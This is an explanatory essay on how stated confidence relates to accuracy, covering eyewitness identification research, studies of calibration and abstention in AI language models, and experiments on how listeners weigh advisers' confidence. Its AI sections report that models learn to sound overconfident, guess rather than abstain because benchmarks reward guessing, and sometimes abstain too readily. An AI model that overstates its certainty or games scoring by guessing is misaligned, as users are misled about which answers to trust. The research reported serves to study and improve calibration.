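A speaker who doesn't mean to exaggerate can still lose information by using words instead of numbers. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

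Later surveys have found similar disagreement. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked people in 2018 to put probabilities on common phrases, and most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. Readers can misread such phrases even when they are defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found in 2009 that people reading sentences from IPCC reports put such terms closer to 50% than the definitions do, even when they could look the definitions up. Readers understood the terms better when the sentences also gave the numbers.

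Even a reader who knows the IPCC's definition can't tell from "likely" whether the writer means 67% or 85%. If adviser C called all 100 answers "likely", C's resolution would fall to zero, although C knew that some were much weaker than others. Vague words also make it hard to track someone's accuracy, because a forecast of "a serious possibility" is never clearly wrong.

Police forces face the same choice when a witness picks someone out. *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method* (Arndorfer and Charman, 2022) reports that experts used to recommend recording the witness's confidence in the witness's own words, but have more recently recommended a scale of words or numbers. Few studies have compared the two methods. The timing of the question matters a great deal.

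### A witness's first identification

In a typical lineup, a witness looks at photographs of the suspect and at least five "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that a witness's confidence is very informative if the police follow five rules. The lineup should include only one suspect, who shouldn't stand out from the fillers. The police should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The officer running it shouldn't know which person is the suspect. And the witness should say how confident they are as soon as they choose.

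A lineup administrator's beliefs can affect a witness's confidence as well as their choice. In an experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, some administrators believed they knew which lineup member was the culprit, though the culprit was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief, even though every administrator was told to follow a script.

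When researchers do follow the rules, confidence separates right from wrong identifications well. In a 2006 study by Brewer and Wells, people watched a video of a staged crime and then viewed lineups, half of which included the culprit. Among those who picked someone, people who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, and people who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9%.

The most confident witnesses were still somewhat overconfident, but those figures count every choice of a filler as a mistake. Choosing a filler can't send anyone to prison, because the police already know the filler is innocent. A jury needs to know how often a witness who picks the suspect has picked the culprit. In three older experiments, Wixted and Wells found that the suspect was the culprit 61.4% of the time when witnesses were least confident and 97.0% when they were most confident. Random choices would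 have given 50% in two of the experiments and 67% in the third, so the least confident identifications were weak evidence.

Those three experiments came from a review of 30 that had helped persuade American courts to distrust confidence. Wixted and Wells could no longer get data for most of the others. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37 in the three, close to the 0.41 in the full set, so they were probably typical. Even correlations this weak can accompany large differences in accuracy. Adviser C is right 95% of the time when confident and 57.5% when not, yet the correlation between C's confidence and accuracy is only 0.46.

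The 97% figure also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. Wixted and Wells note that real lineups may include the culprit less than half the time. If one in four lineups included the culprit, the same witnesses would be right about 92% of the time when most confident and about 35% when least confident. Confidence would still be a useful guide, but about one in twelve of the most confident witnesses would be accusing an innocent person. These estimates treat all three experiments as if half their lineups had included the culprit.

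### How doubt disappears before the trial

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence exonerated him. When Thompson first saw his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police told her she had done well, and her confidence grew. In 2000 she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs. Wixted and Wells see her later account as a sincere error of memory and blame the legal system for ignoring her early doubts.

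Experiments have reproduced this effect many times. A researcher tells some witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect," says nothing to others, and then asks all of them how confident they were when they made the choice. *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, combines the results of such studies, covering 7,000 participants in 20 published articles, according to slides from the National Academies. The comment raised mistaken witnesses' reports of their earlier confidence by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

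Witnesses who had heard the comment also remembered having a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention, each by about half a standard deviation. A jury that uses these details to check a witness's confidence is therefore relying on memories that the same comment has distorted. Most witnesses said the comment hadn't influenced them, but it had influenced them as much as it had the others.

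Feedback raises confidence less in witnesses who chose correctly, so it reduces resolution as well as raising average confidence. Suppose accurate witnesses start out one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones, which gives an AUC of 0.76 if confidence follows a bell curve. If feedback then raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by one standard deviation and that of accurate witnesses by half of one, the AUC falls to 0.64. A jury can't reverse this loss by discounting every witness's confidence by the same amount.

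Confidence can also rise without any comment from the police. Witnesses who expect a cross-examination rehearse what they saw, and rehearsal makes a memory more vivid and easier to recall whether or not it is true. By the trial, nearly all witnesses sound sure. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the trials of people later exonerated by DNA evidence and found that virtually all the mistaken witnesses had identified the defendant in court with high confidence.

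### What the exonerations show

Wixted and Wells cite Garrett's research as evidence that most of these witnesses had been unsure at first, but Garrett disagrees. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) re-examine the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States, 190 of which involved a mistaken eyewitness. Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 of those 190 cases.

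| What the trial records showed | Cases | Share of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness recalled being unsure at first | 34 | 21% |
| Witness first chose a filler, another suspect or nobody | 64 | 40% |
| Witness said they never saw the culprit's face | 15 | 9% |
| At least one of these | 91 | 57% |

In the other 70 cases, nobody knows how confident the witness was at first. Police in the 1980s and 1990s rarely wrote it down, and only four of the 161 cases had a full recording of the identification. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore object when Wixted and others say that none of these witnesses was both mistaken and highly confident at the start.

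Testifying in a 2019 criminal trial, Wixted argued that 91 of the cases had a record of the first test, and that every witness in those cases had made it clear they weren't confident. But lawyers were more likely to bring up an early problem if it was too obvious to ignore, so the 91 may not resemble the other 70. On the other hand, feedback usually makes witnesses forget that they were unsure at first, so the 34 who remembered doubts probably did have them, and some of the 70 may have forgotten theirs.

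Even if all 70 had been certain from the start, this wouldn't show how often certain witnesses are wrong. Exonerations are by definition cases where something went wrong, and Berkowitz and colleagues note that no database records how many witnesses make confident identifications each year. The exonerations are good evidence that confidence in court can be worthless, but they provide little evidence about how reliable a confident first identification is. To measure that, we have to rely on experiments and on studies in police departments.

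Berkowitz and colleagues also list cases where a confident first identification is less reliable. People who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. And a witness may have formed a false belief before the lineup, for example by seeing the suspect's picture in a newspaper.

Police suspected Michael McAlister of a sexual assault because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help. He also closely resembled the real attacker, and after the victim identified him in a lineup, he spent 29 years in prison. A close resemblance, like a false belief, can make a mistaken identification feel just like a correct one. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also match the sketch, so that an innocent suspect doesn't stand out.

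Real lineups often follow some of the five rules and break others. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against concluding that confidence is useless in such cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they think the data show a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy even with some imperfect procedures. They agree with Wixted and Wells that a witness's first statement is likely to be more informative than one made in court months or years later. Berkowitz and colleagues also accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust high confidence.

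In 2021 Wixted and Wells wrote *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* with two of the critics, Garrett and Elizabeth Loftus. They argued that a lineup itself changes a witness's memory, because the suspect's face will seem more familiar the next time, even if the suspect is innocent. So they advised against testing the witness again, including in court.

A witness's confidence can thus be a good guide to accuracy on the day of the lineup but almost useless by the trial. Courts that tell jurors to disregard a witness's confidence altogether, as some American states do, protect defendants from misleading confidence at trial but also discard useful evidence from the lineup. A colleague's confidence may change in the same way after praise, rehearsal or a meeting where everyone else sounded sure, so it is best to ask how sure they are, and write down the answer, before any of that happens.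 Asking early may also make their confidence less likely to change, since Wells and Amy Bradfield found in 1999 that feedback had less effect on witnesses who had first thought privately about how certain they were.

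## How AI systems form and state confidence

Researchers can record what happens inside a language model while it answers a question. They can then compare the probability it calculates for each word it might write next, any internal signals that predict whether its answer is right, and the confidence it states in its reply, in numbers or in words. Most users see only the reply.

### Measuring a model's confidence

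A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

This works less well for longer answers, because the probability of a word isn't the probability that a claim is true. A model that might write either "Lisbon" or "It's Lisbon" divides its probability between two wordings of the same answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that reasoning causes another problem. Once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, it will very probably write "C" next, even if the reasoning was weak.

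To look for internal signals of accuracy, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They mark many of its answers right or wrong and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

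Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared all three kinds of confidence in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google whose internals anyone can download and examine. The model answered 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probes of activations | 0.619 to 0.837 |

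The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, so its percentages were almost as useless as adviser B's. The best probe would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one about five times in six.

Internal signals aren't always so informative. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 answers on subjects including medicine, law and finance from six models that reason at length. They tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence from the models' internal representations or the text of their reasoning, and the best had an AUC of 0.672.

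### Asking the same question again

Another method, which requires no access to the model's internals, is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Any one of these replies could have passed for knowledge, but the disagreement among them made it obvious that the model was guessing.

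Agreement between a model's repeated answers to a question is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses among many possible answers on 30, and has learned a false answer to the other 10. If a user accepts an answer only when two attempts match, nearly all the guesses disappear. About 70 answers remain, 60 of them right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. But more attempts won't expose the 10 false answers. People have the same problem when several of their memories come from one mistaken source.

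Cacioli reports an AUC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but this figure doesn't show what a user could achieve. It is based on how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key. A user without one can only count how many answers agree.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested a consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the method would have lowered their scores on a test that counts only right answers.

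Cacioli tried to teach Gemma to state the confidence shown by its repeated answers. The first attempt failed because it used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second attempt, which wasn't part of the original plan, also included questions the model got wrong. After this training, the model said either "95%" or "5%" almost every time. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked "95%" and 22% of those it marked "5%", and the AUC rose to 0.774. However, its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

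### How training affects confidence

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The scoring rule for this stage, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Models with only this training, called base models, are therefore fairly well calibrated when researchers read their token probabilities.

But even a well-calibrated base model will invent facts. If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model can learn from other birthdays how to write such a sentence, but not which date belongs in it. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a base model's rate of false statements about such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many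 similar facts are missing altogether. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

Models also learn from text how people express confidence. People tend to round percentages, and so do models. In Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from models trained to reason before answering.

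Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and to write replies that people like. Usually, people compare pairs of replies, a second model (the scoring model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to write replies that earn high scores. If the scoring model gives higher scores to confident replies, the first model learns to sound confident. A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues found that scoring models were biased towards confident replies, whether the replies were right or wrong.

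*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open base models with their chat versions on a test of general knowledge. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On average, accuracy rose from 68% in the base models to 73% in the chat versions, but the typical gap between the probability a model gave an answer option and how often that option was right grew from 6 percentage points to 22. These changes reflect all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

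Some of this miscalibration is easy to correct without changing the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind brought GPT-4o's answer probabilities within about 5 percentage points of its accuracy by using a single rule to make them all less extreme. This lowers the model's confidence but doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on a factual test when only right answers counted. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini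 often abstained and made far fewer mistakes.

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

When *L* is zero, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Now suppose the examiner wants people to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, and sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score becomes

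*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p* is above *t*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is below *t*, so answering pays only above that confidence. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 article gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which must be a slip.)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores systems that look up information in documents before replying. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. Under this rule, adviser C would give the 60 answers marked "95%", withhold the other 40, and score 57 − 3 × 4 = 45. Adviser D sorts the answers just as well but marks the two groups "99%" and "85%", so D would answer everything and score 80 − 20 × 4 = 0. An adviser who has to decide when to abstain needs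 accurate labels as well as good resolution, because nobody else can correct the labels before that decision.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that models can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when it is high. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

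The mathematics shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much of models' overconfidence comes from that grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 article, says that tests don't directly cause false answers. The tests matter because developers use the scores to decide which models and training methods to keep.

### What happens inside the models

In several 2026 experiments, researchers changed what happens inside a model to look for the source of its overconfidence. Most used small open models, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

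Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the right one and asked for the rating again. In some cases the rating fell sharply, meaning the model had expressed more confidence in its wrong answer than in the right one.

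The researchers compared the model's activations in the two versions and traced the difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing less than 1% of the connections between components eliminated 74–79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones. They also found similar components in a 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then suppressed ten of these components while the models rated their answers. On one set of questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 57 points to 2, and its Brier score improved from 0.495 to 0.161. A gap of 0.57 implies a calibration error of at least 0.57², or 0.325, on Murphy's measure, and removing that error accounts for nearly all of the 0.334 improvement in the Brier score. Suppressing the components therefore made Llama much less overconfident but hardly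 better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting them more gently in Qwen may have made it somewhat better at this.

Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six open models a question with a possible answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The researchers tested all four options for each question, so the models gave this extra confidence even to answers they wouldn't have chosen.

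Attributing the answer to the user reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. But three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering confidence in all of them would improve calibration without necessarily making it easier to tell which option was right.

The form of the question also affects how much certainty a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B short stories about a hidden object. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so nobody can tell whether it is in the blue one. On such questions the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

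Certainty seemed to be one model's default, while expressing doubt depended on a small set of specialized features in its activations. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in confidence stated in words and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in numerical ratings. A model's numerical rating can therefore be a poor guide to its confidence even when its wording is informative.

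### How models decide to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use an internal confidence signal to decide whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o and three open models (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question, and later saw the same questions with an option to abstain.

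In all four models, confidence in the first round predicted which questions they declined in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easy it was to find relevant information.

To test whether the confidence signal caused Gemma's decision to answer or abstain, the researchers calculated the average difference between its activations on high- and low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma responded to new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these. The rate rose to 66.5% when they shifted its activations toward low confidence and fell to 7.0% when they shifted them toward high confidence.

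This is good evidence that models use a confidence signal, but the resulting decisions can be poor. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same as before, about 60% of those it withheld were correct. As a measure of confidence, its decisions to answer or abstain had an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

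The instructions may have made GPT-4o too cautious, since they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. But it was also cautious when the researchers gave it an explicit threshold. It abstained half the time when its corrected answer probability was 80%, even if the instructions allowed it to answer at 46%. So the same model can sound too sure in its replies and still abstain too readily.

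### Confidence in larger and newer models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions, which resembles the hard-easy effect in people.

LifeEval, a set of questions, measures a model's average confidence separately from how its confidence changes with difficulty. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the person's age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from US life tables, so luck didn't affect the scores. On average, the models were 34.2% confident for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident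 for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

A value near 0 in the last column means confidence fell almost as fast as the chance of success, and a value of 1 means confidence didn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost fully for difficulty.

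The stated confidence of the five reasoning models in the study correlated with the true chance at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. But reasoning may not always help. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident. Both results could be right. On LifeEval, a one-year range is obviously harder than a 20-year range, and reasoning helps a model take that into account. If a model has learned something false, more reasoning may just produce more arguments for the wrong answer.

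Small open models can be far more overconfident on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters on difficult questions with up to ten options. The models got between 16% and 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, known as token probabilities. On easier tests, stated confidence was at least as accurate overall as token probabilities.

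The strength of a model's wording may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the replies it worded strongly, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Its strongly worded replies were only slightly more accurate than its weaker ones. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however they phrased their answers, so their wording did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

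More knowledgeable models don't necessarily abstain when they should. According to Live in the Future, a technology website, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, which was a record when the model came out in April 2026. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten, so for every 100 questions it gave about 37 wrong answers and abstained from about six. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost two, the model would score below zero, which is worse than if it had declined every question. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this result may not describe its current ones.

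### How far models resemble overconfident people

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Oscar winners, and identified drawings. Both groups overestimated how well they would do, and their success rates on the trivia and drawings were similar. But when the researchers later asked how well they had done, only the people adjusted their estimates to match their performance. The tests took place over two years and included several versions of the chatbots.

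Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) followed procedures from experiments on people and found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by between 20% and 60%. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the people in Moore and Healy's quiz experiments. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than the people's did. These were all older models, and the LifeEval results suggest newer reasoning models may adjust their confidence to difficulty much better.

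Most studies of models' confidence ask for one percentage per answer, so they can't separate overprecision from overestimation. Moore's *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026) is designed to compare overprecision in people and models without this problem. Both will spread their probabilities over possible outcomes, and Moore will check whether the spread is too narrow.

Models and people both show the hard-easy effect, but this doesn't mean they become overconfident for the same reason. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* points out that Juslin and colleagues attributed most of the effect in people to how researchers chose and scored the questions. LifeEval avoids some of these problems because its questions follow a fixed pattern and each has a known chance of success. But any person or model whose confidence changes too little with difficulty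 will show the effect, whether because of random error, habit or training.

AI models resemble professional advisers in how they are rewarded. Advisers who compete for customers learn that sounding certain attracts them, and developers train models by rewarding replies that people prefer and guesses that raise test scores. Both advisers and models can express more confidence than their evidence supports, and listeners don't see the gap.

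A model's stated confidence can depend on how someone sets up the conversation, whereas a person's manner is usually fairly consistent. Xu and colleagues found that models stated different levels of confidence when told to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a different race, sex or age, and that these differences followed stereotypes. The format of the answer can also matter. A small model may express doubt in a sentence and then choose the highest number on a confidence scale, so it is risky to assume that confidence stated in one format means the same in another.

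Models also lack some of the signs that people use to detect doubt. Danny Oppenheimer, a researcher on the Carnegie Mellon study, mentions a furrowed brow and a slow answer. But someone can ask a model the same question ten times in separate conversations without the earlier answers affecting the later ones, whereas a person would remember the first answer and probably repeat it.

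## How listeners use stated confidence

A listener with a record of someone's past answers can adjust for how well that person's confidence matches their accuracy, but few listeners keep one. Most have only the claim and how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists have two main hypotheses about how listeners use that confidence. Under the confidence heuristic, people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and believe whoever sounds surest. Under the calibration hypothesis, they trust confidence until they learn that it was unfounded, and then they penalise the speaker.

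Both hypotheses predict that the surest speaker will win when listeners know nothing about anyone's accuracy. They differ only once listeners discover an error.

### When it makes sense to follow the surest speaker

Suppose two people disagree about a question with two possible answers. Both use confidence as adviser C did, so they are right 95% of the time when they say "95%" and 57.5% of the time when they say "57.5%". If one says "95%", the other says "57.5%" and they make their mistakes independently, a listener who sides with the surer one will be right about 93% of the time.

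Advisers A and B were each right 80% of the time, but A always stated 80% confidence and B always stated 95%. When they disagreed, B was right only half the time, so following the more confident adviser was no better than tossing a coin.

Following the surer speaker can also turn out much worse. Adviser D said "85%" about answers that were right only 57.5% of the time. When D says "85%", A says "80%" and they disagree, A is right about three times in four, so a listener who follows D will usually be wrong, even though D's confidence has good resolution and A's has none. Good resolution is enough for comparing one person's claims with each other, but to compare claims from different people, a listener also needs them to mean the same thing by the same level of confidence.

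Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that earlier studies found confident people more persuasive, but that those people were often more accurate too. Listeners may therefore have been right to follow them. To test whether people respond to confidence even when it doesn't reflect accuracy, experimenters have to vary the two separately.

### Preferring the overconfident adviser

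Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. They asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more.

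According to Sah and colleagues, the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser added 15 points, saying "80%" where the other said "65%". But in Price and Stone's third experiment, confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought an adviser had made.

The students may have been judging one stock at a time. When the advisers were right, "80%" was closer to the outcome than "65%", so the overconfident adviser looked better on 18 of the 24 stocks. On the other six, that adviser's forecast was further from the outcome. For a stock with a 65% chance of rising, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2275 for saying "65%" and 0.25 for saying "80%".

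Adding the same 15 points to every estimate does not change their resolution. The experiments therefore show that people can prefer advisers who are too sure on average, but not that they prefer advisers whose confidence is uninformative.

### How errors affect credibility

Confident speakers can lose their advantage when listeners learn about a mistake. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) in which a confident and an unconfident witness gave evidence about a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

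MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence about the particular speaker. In two further experiments, people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether the witnesses had been confident about the right things, not just on how confident or accurate the witnesses were.

These researchers define good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", which weather forecasters would call resolution. If the calibration hypothesis is correct, listeners care about resolution, which they can't create themselves by discounting a speaker's stated confidence.

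A confident error should lower a listener's trust more than a tentative one. Suppose someone says "95%", and the listener thinks they are equally likely to be like B, who is right 80% of the time at that level, or like C, who is right 95% of the time. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the chance that the speaker is like B rises from 50% to 80%. The listener should now expect the speaker's next "95%" to be right about 83% of the time, down from 87.5%. If the speaker had instead said "57.5%" and been wrong, the listener would know the speaker was like C, because B never admits doubt, and should expect the next "95%" to be right 95% of the time.

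In this example, one confident error justifies only a small penalty, and people may well overreact to it. Five confident errors in a row would make the speaker about a thousand times more likely to be like B.

### When feedback is missing or costs something

Sah and colleagues tested both hypotheses with real rewards for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, an invented adviser, said to have seen the whole body, suggested a ten-pound range and said how confident they were, and participants could then revise their guess. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and within each group some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time.

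Afterwards, participants rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. In support of the calibration hypothesis, confidence helped accurate advisers, who scored 4.00 with it and 3.67 without it, but hurt inaccurate ones, who scored 2.23 with it and 2.84 without it.

The researchers also measured each adviser's influence, which was 0 if participants ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. Accurate advisers had an influence of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Advisers' confidence made no significant difference to their influence.

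In a second experiment, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some always learned whether their adviser had been right, and some never did. Others could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, and each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
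| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Confidence made a significant difference only when feedback was missing or cost something. In those conditions, accuracy had no significant effect on influence.

People's ratings of their advisers didn't always match how much they followed the advice. Without feedback, participants rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54, compared with 4.41 when they could see that the advisers were accurate. But they followed the advice about equally in both cases, with an influence of 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. Asking people how much they trust a source may therefore underestimate how much they rely on it.

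When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Checking confident advisers less often is reasonable if they are usually right, but it made people least likely to discover the errors of the advisers they followed most. People who never paid gave confident advisers about twice as much influence as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who paid gave both the same influence. The people who paid may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

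The two studies may disagree about feedback because they used very different advisers. Price and Stone's students got feedback, but their two advisers made the same predictions and differed in confidence by only 15 points. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students, who apparently had no money at stake, may also have paid less attention to accuracy.

Neither study tested whether listeners can detect poor resolution in one speaker. Each of the weight-guessing advisers was either always right or always wrong, with roughly the same confidence throughout, so participants could learn whether to trust an adviser but not whether the adviser's confidence showed which answers to trust. Learning the second would take longer in ordinary life, because a listener has to remember how sure someone sounded about many claims and how those claims turned out.

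### Confidence that nobody can disprove

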